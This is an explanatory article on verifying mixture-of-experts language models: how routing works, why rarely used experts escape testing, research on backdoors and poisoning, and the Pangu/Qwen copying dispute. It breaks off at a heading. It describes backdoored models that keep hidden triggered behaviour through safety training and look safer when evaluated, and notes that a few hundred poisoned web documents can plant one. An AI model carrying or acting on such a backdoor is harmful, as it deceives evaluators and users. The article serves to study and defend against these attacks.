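# Mixture-of-experts models: verifying how their experts were trained and whether any hides a backdoor

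## How a mixture-of-experts model works and what a backdoor is

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model is a neural network in which some layers consist of several sub-networks, called experts, of which only a few run for each piece of text. In an early version from 1992, Hampshire and Waibel trained six small networks to recognise speech sounds from six Japanese speakers, and by the end of training five of the networks had each specialised in one speaker. Developers of large language models later adopted the idea because a model with many experts can store a great deal but needs only enough computation to run a few of them for each word.

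Anyone can download several of the largest mixture-of-experts models. The download includes the weights of every expert (the numbers set by training), but often not the training data or code. The weights do not show how they were trained. Someone may have copied an expert from another model, altered a few experts after the original training, or given one a backdoor, which means training it to misbehave on a particular input that ordinary tests would never contain. How far an outsider can check for any of this depends on how the experts fit into the model.

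### From a dense layer to experts and a router

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers called a vector. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, the vectors pass through a stack of layers, each with two main parts. The first part, attention, moves information between tokens, so the vector for "bank" can reflect the word "river" earlier in the sentence. The second, the feed-forward network, works on each token's vector separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix of weights, applies a simple non-linear function, multiplies by another matrix to return to the original length, and adds the result to the vector it started with. In an ordinary, or dense, model, every token in a given layer goes through the same feed-forward network and uses all of its weights.

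An MoE layer has many feed-forward networks in that place, plus a router that picks among them. The router is small. In Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, it is a single matrix that turns a token's vector of 7,168 numbers into 896 scores, one for each expert (*GC-MoE K3*, 2026). The layer runs the 16 experts with the highest scores and skips the rest. This is called top-k routing, with k = 16 here. Many models also have shared experts, which run for every token, but some do not. Qwen3-235B-A22B, for example, has 128 experts per layer, selects eight of them, and has no shared expert, according to the review *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026).

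The output of the layer is the sum of both parts:

$$y = \sum_{j} S_j(x) + \sum_{i \in T_k(x)} p_i \, E_i(x)$$

Here $x$ is the token's input vector, $S_j(x)$ is the output of shared expert $j$, and $E_i(x)$ is the output of routed expert $i$. $T_k(x)$ is the set of $k$ experts the router selects for the token, and the routing weight $p_i$ sets how much expert $i$ contributes to the sum. The notation for the routed part follows *Shaping Latent Mixture-of-Experts* (2026). Individual models add steps around the sum, such as rescaling the combined vector, but the second sum always runs over the selected experts only.

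The word "expert" can mislead, because an expert is part of a single layer, cannot produce text by itself, and need not have a speciality that a person would recognise. Developers also use the word for a complete model trained in a particular field. DeepSeek-AI, another Chinese developer, explains in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that it trained separate experts of this kind in mathematics, coding and other fields, then merged their abilities into one model.

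### One token and four experts

In a layer with four experts, no shared expert, and top-2 routing, the router might give a token scores of 2.0, 1.0, 0.1 and −1.0. Experts 1 and 2 have the highest scores, so they run. A common method, the softmax, turns their two scores into routing weights by raising the number e to each score and dividing each result by the total. The powers are 7.39 for expert 1 and 2.72 for expert 2, which add up to 10.11, so the weights are about 0.73 and 0.27.

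Suppose that, at one position in the output vector, expert 1 produces 10 and expert 2 produces 20. The layer's output there is 0.73 × 10 + 0.27 × 20 = 12.7. Experts 3 and 4 contribute nothing because they didn't run.

Replacing expert 4 with random numbers, or with a network trained to do harm, would not change the output for this token. The 12.7 and every other position in the vector would stay the same, since expert 4 has no term in the sum. Its score would also stay at −1.0, because the router computes the score without using the expert's own weights. If no token in a test selects a particular expert, the model would give the same answers with any other network in that slot (setting aside serving software that caps how many tokens an expert may take and drops the overflow), so the test provides no evidence about that expert.

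Other scoring rules give different weights. Kimi K3 passes each score through a sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and then divides each selected expert's value by the sum of those values. The scores in the example would then give weights of roughly 0.55 and 0.45, and expert 4 would still contribute nothing.

The chance that a test misses an expert altogether depends on expert usage, the fraction of tokens for which the router selects that expert. If the usage is one token in ten million and selections are independent, a test of a million tokens has about a 90% chance of never running the expert. The real chance is probably higher, because neighbouring tokens in a document tend to share a topic and so selections are not quite independent. A tester with the weights can record the router's choices and keep adding texts until every expert has run. This is worth doing,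 but it does not rule out a backdoor, because an expert is a non-linear function of thousands of numbers and can behave normally on a few hundred inputs but differently on others.

### Load balancing

Routers tend to overuse a few experts during training. An expert that happens to be slightly better early on receives more tokens, learns more from them, and so receives still more, while the other experts learn little. Uneven use also slows the model, because developers spread the experts over many chips and a layer cannot finish until its busiest expert has finished. For both reasons, developers try to make the router distribute tokens evenly.

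The older method adds a penalty to the quantity that training minimises. In its simplest form, with one expert selected per token, the penalty is the number of experts times the sum of $f_i \times P_i$ over all experts, where $f_i$ is the share of tokens sent to expert $i$ and $P_i$ is the average probability the router gave that expert. If four experts share the tokens and probability equally, the penalty is 4 × 4 × (¼ × ¼) = 1. If one expert gets all the tokens and probability, the penalty rises to 4.

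A newer method gives each expert a bias, a number that the router adds to the expert's score when choosing which experts to run, but not when computing their routing weights. Training raises the bias of experts that are used too little and lowers the bias of those used too much. In the example above, a bias of 1.0 on expert 3 would raise its score from 0.1 to 1.1, ahead of expert 2. Experts 1 and 3 would then run, with weights of about 0.87 and 0.13, computed from their original scores of 2.0 and 0.1. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4 both have a correction bias of this kind. Changing one bias can change which experts run even if the experts themselves are unchanged, so a comparison between two copies of a model has to include the router and its biases as well as the experts.

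Experts can be used equally over the whole of training but very unevenly on any one subject. Suppose the training text is half computer code and half prose, and the router selects one expert for 90% of the code tokens and 10% of the prose tokens. That expert handles 50% of all tokens, which is exactly an equal share in a layer with four experts and top-2 routing. Someone who tests the model only on prose will see that expert used on one token in ten. The gap between an expert's overall share and its share on one subject can be far wider with hundreds of experts and more finely divided subjects.

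Developers often want this, since an expert that must process an equal share of every text has little room to specialise. Qwen3's designers balanced expert use over a very large batch of mixed text. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* explains that this lets the routed experts learn widely used abilities without a shared expert. DeepSeek-AI did add a penalty for imbalance within a single sequence of text, but gave it a weight of only 0.0001, which it says is enough to prevent extreme cases.

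In the first three layers of DeepSeek-V4, a fixed formula, rather than learned scores, assigns experts according to the token's identity. An inspector could therefore list in advance every token that reaches a given expert in those layers. If the formula spreads a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens evenly over 384 experts, with six experts for each token, each expert's list would have around 2,000 tokens, and a test could include them all. In the other 58 layers, no such list exists because the choice of experts depends on the token's vector, which depends on all the text before it.

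### The size of current models

Developers quote two sizes for an MoE model. Total parameters are all the weights in the file, and active parameters are the ones that a single token uses. *Kimi K3* (2026) reports 2.8 trillion total parameters and 104 billion active ones, or 3.7%. In each layer, a token uses 16 of the model's 896 routed experts, or 1.8%, a share that *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) calls the expert activation ratio. The share of active parameters is higher because attention, the shared experts and some other parts run for every token.

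The model card, Hugging Face's *Kimi K3*, lists 93 layers, one of them dense. The other 92 are MoE layers with 896 routed experts each, or 82,432 in total, and each token passes through 1,472 of them. Each expert has three weight matrices of 3,584 by 3,072, about 33 million weights. The routed experts therefore hold some 2.7 trillion weights, around 97% of the model, so almost all the weights an inspector would have to vouch for are in experts, most of which any given token skips.

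*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a much smaller model in which the experts, including shared ones, also hold most of the parameters (29.8 billion of 31.7 billion).

| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | MoE layers | Routed experts per layer | Selected per token | Shared experts per layer | Routed experts in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 92 | 896 | 16 | 2 | 82,432 |
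| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 61 | 384 | 6 | 1 | 23,424 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 43 | 256 | 6 | 1 | 11,008 |
| Indic-first model | 31.7 billion | 3.3 billion | 23 | 128 | 6 | 1 | 2,944 |

Newer releases follow the same pattern. Amazon (2026) announced an open-weight model, Ergo, on 1 December 2026 and compared it with Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot's successor to K3. According to Mint's *Amazon launches Ergo*, the model has 1.1 trillion parameters, 55 billion of them active, and each layer selects eight of 256 routed experts and runs one shared expert.

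Kimi K3 can have so many experts partly because it compresses each token's vector from 7,168 numbers to 3,584 before the routed experts receive it. According to *Shaping Latent Mixture-of-Experts*, halving the width lets a designer double both the number of experts and the number selected without adding routed weights. All the routed experts in a layer share the matrices that compress the vector and expand it again. Altering one of those matrices would change what every routed expert in the layer contributes, and a check of the experts alone would not detect the alteration.

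If Kimi K3 used its experts evenly, each would run for 1.8% of tokens. A test of 100,000 tokens would then run each expert about 1,800 times, so coverage would hardly be a problem. The experts that matter for hidden behaviour are those that run far less often than that on the tester's own texts.

### What a backdoor is

A backdoor is behaviour that someone has deliberately trained into a model and that appears only when a trigger is present. The trigger may be a phrase in the input or a condition under which the model runs. The attacker wants the model to reliably do what they chose when the trigger is present, and otherwise to behave like a clean model and be just as capable, so that no one notices the backdoor.

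Researchers measure the two aims separately. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs on which it behaves normally. Some researchers also measure how often the model behaves normally on inputs that contain something similar to the trigger. A high score on this measure means that near misses rarely set off the backdoor, which makes it harder for a tester to find. A model can score close to 100% on all three measures, but a standard evaluation measures only clean accuracy because it contains no triggers.

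Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, described the problem for people who pay someone else to train a network or who start from one they have downloaded. They built classifiers of handwritten digits and street signs that did as well as the best networks on the user's own test images but failed on inputs the attacker chose. These networks were dense, and a dense model can pass every test and still contain a backdoor, even though each test runs all of its feed-forward weights. Routing makes the problem worse because a trigger can change which experts run, and so run weights that ordinary text rarely uses.

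An obvious response to a backdoor is to train the behaviour away. *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, tested this by deliberately putting backdoors into language models and then applying standard safety training. According to a survey, *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the backdoors could persist through fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs chosen to bring out its bad behaviour. In some cases adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so it looked safer in evaluation without being safer. Because the researchers planted the backdoors themselves, the result is evidence of how well a backdoor can survive safety training, but it doesn't show how often models acquire backdoors in practice.

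An attacker who wants to plant a backdoor but has no access to the training run may still be able to put documents on the public web, where developers collect their data. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker needs to control some percentage of the training text, which for a large model would be an enormous amount. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a collaboration of the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and others. They trained 72 dense models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger.

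The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. Success also depended on the absolute number of poisoned examples in the later fine-tuning stage, where the backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests.

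This result may not fully carry over to the models in the table. Gibberish is a crude behaviour, chosen because it is easy to measure, and 13 billion parameters is small next to those models. None of the models trained from scratch was an MoE. When a poisoned document passes through an MoE layer, most of what the layer learns from it goes to the experts that the router selected, and it is unclear whether that would raise or lower the number of documents needed. The result still suggests that a backdoor could enter during the original training without anyone at the developer knowing.

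Souly and colleagues also continued training some poisoned models on clean text. The attack success rate declined slowly, by amounts that varied with how the poisoned examples had been mixed in. They had only three cases and drew no general rule from them. Together with *Sleeper Agents*, these results mean that later training on good data may weaken a backdoor or may leave it working, so such training is poor evidence of whether a model still has a working backdoor.

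### Three questions about an expert

It helps to separate three questions about a downloaded model, because evidence that answers one can be useless for another.

An expert may have started from random weights or from a copy of a dense model's feed-forward layer, a practice known as upcycling. It may also have come from another company's model or an outside contributor. Its weights can carry traces of its origin, and records kept during training can document it, if they exist and there is reason to trust them. An expert with a disputed origin may still be harmless.

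Most released models are trained further, often by people other than the original developer, and that training may alter a few experts or all of them. An inspector can find out exactly which experts changed by comparing the weights with a trusted checkpoint, an earlier copy that the inspector has reason to believe is unaltered. This is much harder without such a copy. A difference in the weights doesn't prove that there is a backdoor, because ordinary fine-tuning, such as training a model to answer medical questions, changes experts too.

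The question of whether any expert is malicious concerns both behaviour and intent, since a backdoor is planted deliberately but a model can also pick up odd conditional behaviour by accident. The answers to the other two questions don't settle this one. An expert identical to the one in the trusted checkpoint may have learned a backdoor from a few hundred documents in the original training data, before that checkpoint was saved. The backdoor also doesn't have to be in a routed expert, since attention, the shared experts and the router are trained too, and a trigger can work through any of them.

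## OLMoE: what can be learned about experts when everything is released

Most developers who release a mixture-of-experts model publish the weights and little else. When the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research institute in Seattle, released OLMoE in September 2024, it also published the training data, code and logs, along with a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) for every 5,000 steps of training, or about 240 in all. *OLMoE* (Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues, 2024) compares this release with those of eleven other models and model families. Only one of them, OpenMoE, came with its full training code and a way to rebuild the data, and none came with logs.

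Each of OLMoE's 16 layers has 64 experts and no shared expert. The router selects eight experts per layer, so each token passes through 128 of the model's 1,024 experts. With 6.9 billion weights, OLMoE is about one four-hundredth the size of Kimi K3, so results from it may not hold for the largest models. But it shows how much an outsider can learn about experts under the best conditions, with everything released.

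### Which experts handle which text

The OLMoE team measured specialisation by subject as the share of a subject's tokens that the router sends to each expert. If the router ignored the subject, each expert would receive 8/64 of the tokens, or 12.5%. On scientific papers, the router sent nearly every token to the first expert in the first layer. Many other experts received far more or far less than 12.5% of the tokens from papers or computer code. The router used the experts much more evenly on text from a general web crawl.

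Muennighoff and colleagues made the same measurement on Mixtral-8x7B, an earlier model from the French company Mistral, and found that it used its experts almost equally on every subject. They suspect this is because Mistral made Mixtral by upcycling, so all the experts in a layer started as the same network and stayed similar. They had no access to Mixtral's training records, so this remains a guess.

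To measure specialisation by vocabulary, the OLMoE paper counts how often a given expert was the router's top choice for each token in the model's vocabulary. In layer 7, expert 7 was the top choice for 98% of the occurrences of "Jesus" and 90% of those of "God". Expert 3 was the top choice for 91% of the occurrences of "brother" and 72% of those of "father". Expert 43 handled place names, and expert 27 handled many characters from Cyrillic and Devanagari, the script used for Hindi. Expert 0 handled most occurrences of "pills", "password" and "Essay", which looks like the vocabulary of spam pages. These roles emerged in training without anyone assigning them.

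In later layers, the choice of expert depended more on the token the model was about to produce than on the one it had just read, so a list of the tokens sent to an expert is a poor guide to what it does in those layers. The published list also leaves out any token that appeared fewer than ten times in the sample of web text, so it could miss a backdoor's trigger, which an attacker would probably choose to be rare.

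### How early the routing settled

The OLMoE paper also uses the public checkpoints to measure when the router's choices settled. For each token, it counts how many of the eight experts selected at an earlier checkpoint were also selected at the end of training. Random selection would give an overlap of 12.5%. After 5,000 steps, or about 20 billion tokens, the overlap had reached about 60% in some layers. (The paper describes this point as 1% of training, but 20 billion is closer to 0.4% of the run's 5.1 trillion tokens.) After 40% of training, the overlap had reached about 80%. The first layer took much longer to settle than the others.

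This measures only which experts the router selects. The weights inside the experts kept changing for the rest of training, so an expert could receive much the same tokens from early on and still learn something new from them much later. An inspector who suspects a particular behaviour can test each saved checkpoint for it, find roughly when it appeared, and then look at the data from that part of training.

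Even so, OLMoE's experts are hard to verify. The training data contains about 3.1 billion documents, and web pages supply 95% of its tokens. The 250 poisoned documents that were enough to plant a backdoor in the experiments by Souly and colleagues would be one in 12 million here. An inspector can't read all the data, and searching it requires some idea of what to look for. Someone could also tamper with a copy of the model after its release, and researchers have since shown that OLMoE's rarely used experts can carry a backdoor.

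### What a weights file contains

A typical open-weight release consists of a set of matrices, with labels for their layer and function, and a short configuration file. The dimensions that Muennighoff and colleagues published give the approximate contents of OLMoE's file:

| Part of OLMoE | Number of weights | Share of the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 experts, with three matrices each | 6.44 billion | 93.1% |
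| Attention in 16 layers | 268 million | 3.9% |
| Tables that convert tokens to vectors and back | 206 million | 3.0% |
| 16 routers | 2.1 million | 0.03% |

Each expert has about 6.3 million weights. The router in each layer is a matrix with 64 rows of 2,048 numbers, one row for each expert.

The configuration file gives the settings needed to run the model, such as the number of layers, the number of experts in each, how many of them to select, and the size of the vocabulary. Running a model doesn't require its learning rate, the order of its training data or the random numbers it started from, so developers can leave these out. The OLMoE paper compares OLMoE's training settings with those of JetMoE, whose weights are public, but has question marks for how JetMoE's weights were initialised and for several settings of its training algorithm.

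An inspector with such a file can still run the model on any text, record every routing decision, measure what each expert adds to the output, and see what happens when they remove one. They can't see which documents shaped an expert or what its weights were a month before release. If the developer kept training records, those might supply this information, but they don't come with the weights.

### Why expert numbers carry no meaning

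The experts in a layer are numbered by their order in the model file, which is arbitrary. The router computes the score for expert 5 by multiplying the token's vector by row 5 of its matrix. If someone swaps experts 5 and 41 in the file and also swaps rows 5 and 41 of the router, a token that previously selected expert 5 now selects expert 41, which is the same network with the same score and routing weight. The layer adds up the same eight outputs, though perhaps in a different order, so the result is the same apart from possible rounding in the last digits. In a model whose router adds a balancing bias to each score, the two experts' biases have to be swapped too.

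The 64 experts in a layer can be arranged in 64! (about 10⁸⁹) ways, and every arrangement gives the same model. Expert 27 in layer 7 has no special connection with expert 27 in layer 8 or in any other model.

The 1,024 internal units of each OLMoE expert can also be reordered, along with the matching rows and columns of its matrices, without changing the expert's output. Two networks that compute the same thing can therefore look unrelated until someone reorders one to match the other. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) extends research on this problem to MoE models.

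To check whether two models share an origin, an inspector first has to find the expert in the second model that is most similar to each expert in the first. Anyone can shuffle a model's experts without hurting its performance, so expert 5 in a copy may not resemble expert 5 in the original. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the values of the weights but not their positions, so an inspector can usually compare a fine-tuned model with a trusted checkpoint number by number.

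### Why usage is not function

Routing counts are easy to collect, but they show only how often an expert ran. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) points out that a selected expert can produce a vector close to zero and so contribute almost nothing. The paper ranks texts by the size of an expert's output multiplied by its routing weight, which is the amount the expert adds to the token's vector.

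Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, measured how far usage and contribution can differ. They studied three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 128 experts per layer and selects eight. For each layer, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses the layer's output as a combination of a few patterns from a set of about a million. Many of these patterns correspond to something a person can recognise, such as a Java import statement. Because the layer's output is a sum over experts, they could calculate exactly how much each expert contributed to each pattern's activation.

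In layer 30, the expert with the largest routing weight for a token had 23% of the total weight on average, and the one with the eighth-largest had 7%. The largest contributor to a pattern supplied 51% on average, and the smallest 0.5%. Many of the experts recorded as active in a routing log therefore contributed little to any given pattern.

An expert can also handle several unrelated subjects. Expert 72 in the same layer handles algorithms and data structures, and also exercise and health. A list of the tokens sent to it is mostly words like "the" and "of", and even after the researchers removed the most common words and reweighted the rest, the algorithms were barely visible. One of the patterns it drives becomes active only at the "less than or equal to" sign in a binary search, a standard method for finding an item in a sorted list, but a token list would show only the sign and not the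 binary search around it.

### Whether experts have describable roles

Herbst and colleagues argue that most experts can be described in a sentence. They labelled every expert in eight layers of OLMoE, as well as experts in two other models. For each expert, they gave a language model the 20 passages in which it contributed most and asked for a one-sentence description. A language model was then given ten passages that activated the expert and ten that did not, and used the description to pick out those that did. Most descriptions had an F1 score above 0.8. F1 combines the share of activating passages found with the share of picks that were correct, and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.8 is good, but less impressive given that picking all 20 passages would score 0.67.

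Most of the descriptions were of narrow tasks. One OLMoE expert closes brackets in LaTeX, a language for typesetting mathematics, and another completes the abbreviations used in role-playing games. Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts specialize in small tasks, and that earlier researchers looked at the wrong level when they asked whether experts handled whole subjects or individual words.

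They then tested the labels on new sentences. For 30 OLMoE experts, they wrote prompts that should make the expert run and promote a certain word, such as "room" after "the elephant in the". In most cases, the expert was among the eight largest contributors to that word in its layer. On prompts written for other experts, it was inactive 80% of the time. An expert chosen at random would be inactive on any given token 87.5% of the time, so the evidence for the labels comes mainly from the prompts that matched them.

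In a dense model, a single unit often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. In a separate experiment, Herbst and colleagues tried to detect 58 concepts from individual units in 12 models. They did better with MoE experts than with dense layers, particularly where the router selects a small share of the experts. Part of the advantage may come from the method, which took the best result from any expert in the model. An MoE with a thousand experts therefore has many more chances of a good result than a dense model with a few dozen layers. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) found the same tendency in very small networks trained on artificial data, but left open whether it holds in large transformers.

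Zhuo and colleagues also found roles narrower than whole subjects, though some look more like small subjects than tasks. In layer 30, 87% of the sampled patterns driven mainly by expert 50 concerned Java development, compared with 2% of a random sample from the other experts. They found separate experts for web pages, geometry and arithmetic. They warn that they studied only one model, on texts they chose themselves, and that a sparse autoencoder describes what a layer does imperfectly.

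Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, disagree with much of this, partly based on OLMoE itself. They grouped the questions in MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, into nine subject areas and listed the eight experts with the most routing weight in each. For each pair of lists, they divided the number of experts on both by the number on either. The average for OLMoE was 0.87, and identical lists would score 1. In the three OLMoE layers they show in detail, two or three experts received 30% to 44% of the routing weight across all subjects. They call this group a "standing committee" and suggest that it handles grammar and the structure of reasoning while other experts supply specialist knowledge.

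The two sets of results for OLMoE conflict less than they seem to. Wang and colleagues normally recorded the routing at the last token of each question, and the end of a multiple-choice question is probably much the same in chemistry as in law. Muennighoff and colleagues counted every token, in texts as different as computer code and books. The committee's membership also depends on how many experts OLMoE selects. When Wang and colleagues reduced that number from eight to six, only 39% of the original members remained.

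They also removed the committee from one layer at a time in another model, DeepSeek-V2-Lite. In the layers they highlight, this reduced the model's share of correct answers from 39% to between 3% and 12%. Guessing would give 25%, so the removal seems to have damaged the model's ability to answer at all. They acknowledge that they did not remove other experts of similar importance for comparison, so the result doesn't show that these experts have a special role.

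How much experts specialise may depend a good deal on training. Based on experiments with a 559-million-parameter model, *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2025) attributes specialisation to the training recipe rather than the type of router. An expert without an obvious role is therefore not suspicious in itself.

I think the evidence supports modest use of labels, because many experts have a main role that a person can describe, at least on ordinary text.

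A label based on the 20 passages where an expert contributes most leaves out everything else the expert does, and it can't reflect a backdoor if none of the texts contains its trigger. Herbst and colleagues advise treating labels as tentative and not relying on interpretability alone to guarantee safety.

A behaviour can also be spread over many parts of the model. In OLMoE, attention and 128 experts all add to each token's vector. In layer 30 of Qwen3-30B-A3B, no single expert supplied even a fifth of the contribution for about 14% of the patterns. The method of Zhuo and colleagues also doesn't trace how earlier layers helped produce a pattern. Finding each of OLMoE's 1,024 experts harmless on its own would not show that they are harmless in combination.

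### How much testing can cover

Without a reliable way to read an expert's function from its weights, an inspector has to run the model and look at what it does. The number of possible routes is enormous. The number of ways to choose eight experts from 64 is

$$\binom{64}{8} = \frac{64!}{8!\,56!} = 4{,}426{,}165{,}368$$

and that is for one layer. OLMoE's training run had enough tokens to use each of these sets more than a thousand times. Two layers together have about 2 × 10¹⁹ combinations, nearly four million for every token in the run.

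These figures are upper bounds. Real text produces only some of the possible vectors, and the router sends similar vectors to similar experts, so far fewer routes must actually occur. Testing every route is unnecessary anyway, since testing a route once would not show that it is free of a backdoor.

Random testing gives a more useful bound. If a model produces a bad output on a fraction $p$ of inputs, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent tests is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for $p$ gives approximately $3/n$. After 1,000 tests with no bad output, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 0.3%. After a million, it is about three in a million, which would still allow up to about 300 bad outputs a day in a service that handles 100 million requests a day.

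The bound is weaker for a rarely used expert. If only one test in 10,000 reaches the expert, about 100 in a million tests will, and the bound for inputs that reach it is about 3%.

It also applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the tests, whereas an attacker chooses when to use a trigger. If a trigger phrase never occurs in the kind of text the tester uses, running more of that text will not reveal it, but the phrase can still work every time the attacker types it.

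Trying every possible trigger becomes impractical as triggers get longer. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 2.5 billion two-token sequences. At 1,000 sequences a second, testing them all would take about a month, and testing every three-token sequence would take around 4,000 years. Even the two-token search would cover each pair only in the contexts the tester chose, and it would miss a trigger that depends on the meaning of a passage or on the conditions under which the model runs.

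## Pangu Pro MoE: the dispute over whether experts were copied from another model

An inspector may learn something about a model's origin from its weights, even after learning little from running it. In July 2025, a group calling itself HonestAGI used evidence from weights to accuse the Chinese company Huawei of building Pangu Pro MoE from a competitor's dense model. Huawei denied the accusation, and no one has independently settled the question.

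### The accusation and the denial

Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, an open-weight model with 72 billion parameters, on 30 June 2025. On 4 July, HonestAGI posted a paper on the code-sharing site GitHub claiming that the model was derived from Qwen2.5-14B, a dense model from Alibaba. The paper, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), also accused Huawei of violating copyright and fabricating parts of its technical report. It lists six authors but no institution apart from "Honest AGI Community". zhangxinyue (2025) reported on the news site TMTPost that the author was unnamed and claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica.

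Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab replied on 5 July that its model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen* (2025). The lab acknowledged using code from other open-source models but said it had marked the copyright and followed the licences, as Zhang (2025) reported in *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. It did not say which code it had used, according to Dunya News' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen*. This admission has little bearing on whether the experts were copied, because a developer can reuse the code that runs a layer without reusing its weights.

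The analysis later disappeared from GitHub, though The Decoder found an archived copy (*Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*). ETO's *China's AI Action Plan* (2025), a digest of Chinese technology news, lists a report that a former employee had accused Huawei of reusing elements of Qwen. This is testimony about how the model was made, which outsiders can't check against the weights alone.

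A year later, Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) wrote in *modelDNA* that the dispute had taken place in the press and that no neutral party had been able to rerun the numbers. An early checkpoint of Pangu Pro MoE would do much to settle it, because Qwen's weights are public and a copied network still closely resembles its source at the start of training. Huawei released the training code for openPangu-2.0, a later model, in September 2026 (TechNode, *Huawei open-sources openPangu-2.0 pretraining, SFT and RL code*, 2026), but that code doesn't show which weights Pangu Pro MoE started from.

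### How upcycling works

HonestAGI claimed that Huawei had made Pangu Pro MoE by upcycling Qwen2.5-14B. Pangu could not be a simple copy, because Qwen2.5-14B has only about a fifth as many parameters. *Router Upcycling* (2025) describes the basic method. The developer takes a trained dense model, copies a layer's feed-forward network several times to make the experts, and adds a router with random weights. The developer keeps the attention and other parts, then continues training the model on more text.

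At first, the router's choices make no difference. If every expert computes the same function $E(x)$ and the routing weights add up to 1, the layer's output is

$$\sum_{i \in T_k(x)} p_i\,E(x) = E(x)\sum_{i \in T_k(x)} p_i = E(x)$$

which is what the dense layer produced. With routing weights of 0.73 and 0.27, two experts that both output 10 still give 10.

The experts diverge because they learn from different tokens. When a token goes to experts 1 and 2, a training step adjusts those two but not experts 3 and 4. Experts 1 and 2 also receive different corrections, since each correction depends on the expert's routing weight. As the experts become better at different things, the router learns to send them different tokens, which makes them diverge further.

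This can be slow, so developers often make the copies differ from the start. *SPRI* (2026) describes one method that adds random noise to some of the copied weights and another, drop upcycling, that replaces some of them with random values.

Others cut the dense network into pieces. Its output is a sum over its hidden units, so splitting the units in half makes two smaller networks whose outputs add up to the original output. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) gives an example in which the developer duplicates each half to make four experts and sets up the router so that it always picks one copy of each half. Of the six possible pairs of experts, two are identical and four have no weights in common. Finding that most pairs of experts in a layer differ therefore does not show that the developer trained them from scratch.

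Developers often say that they upcycled a model. Alibaba made Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B from the dense Qwen1.5-1.8B, and Qwen2-57B-A14B from Qwen2-7B. *Marco-MoE* (2026) describes a family of multilingual models made by slicing up a dense model and then applying drop upcycling.

### Comparing experts with each other

An inspector who doesn't know the suspected source can still look for traces of upcycling by comparing the experts in one layer. A simple measure is cosine similarity, which treats two matrices as long lists of numbers and equals 1 if the lists are the same up to scale. Each matrix in an OLMoE expert has about 2.1 million numbers, and two unrelated random lists of that length would typically have a cosine similarity within 0.001 of zero. A value of 0.1 would therefore be very hard to explain by chance.

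Copies also keep their hidden units in the same order, which experts trained separately would have no reason to share.

Experts trained from scratch could still have similar weights, even if each started from its own random values, because all the experts in a layer learn from the output of the same earlier layers. The right baseline is the similarity found in models known to have been trained from scratch, which may not be zero. Muennighoff and colleagues suspected Mistral of upcycling Mixtral because Mixtral's router used the experts so evenly, which is weaker evidence than a comparison of the weights would be. Even strong similarity between experts would not identify their source, since a developer can upcycle its own dense model.

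### What HonestAGI measured

The 0.927 correlation reported in headlines comes from the attention matrices, not the experts. Yoon and colleagues preferred to use these matrices because upcycling can alter the feed-forward weights directly.

Attention uses four matrices in each layer, called query, key, value and output. For each matrix, the paper calculates the standard deviation of its weights, which measures how widely they spread around their average. This gives four lists for each model, each with one number per layer. The paper rescales each list to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then calculates the correlation between the matching lists from two models. If the models have different numbers of layers, it stretches the shorter list by interpolation.

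The correlations between Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen2.5-14B were 0.867 for query, 0.928 for key, 0.939 for value and 0.973 for output, averaging 0.927. In a comparison of twelve models, most pairs scored between 0.3 and 0.7.

Yoon and colleagues also checked models with a known history. The curves for Llama-3.1-70B hardly changed when Nvidia fine-tuned it, and those for Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B stayed close to those of its dense source. These checks show that a derived model usually matches its source. The accusation depends on the converse, that a matching model must be derived. The important cases for testing that are models trained independently but in similar ways.

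They also compared feed-forward weights and found that the curves for Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B were very similar. For contrast, they showed that the curves for Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2-57B-A14B differed, but one pair isn't enough to show how often unrelated models match.

### How unrelated models could match

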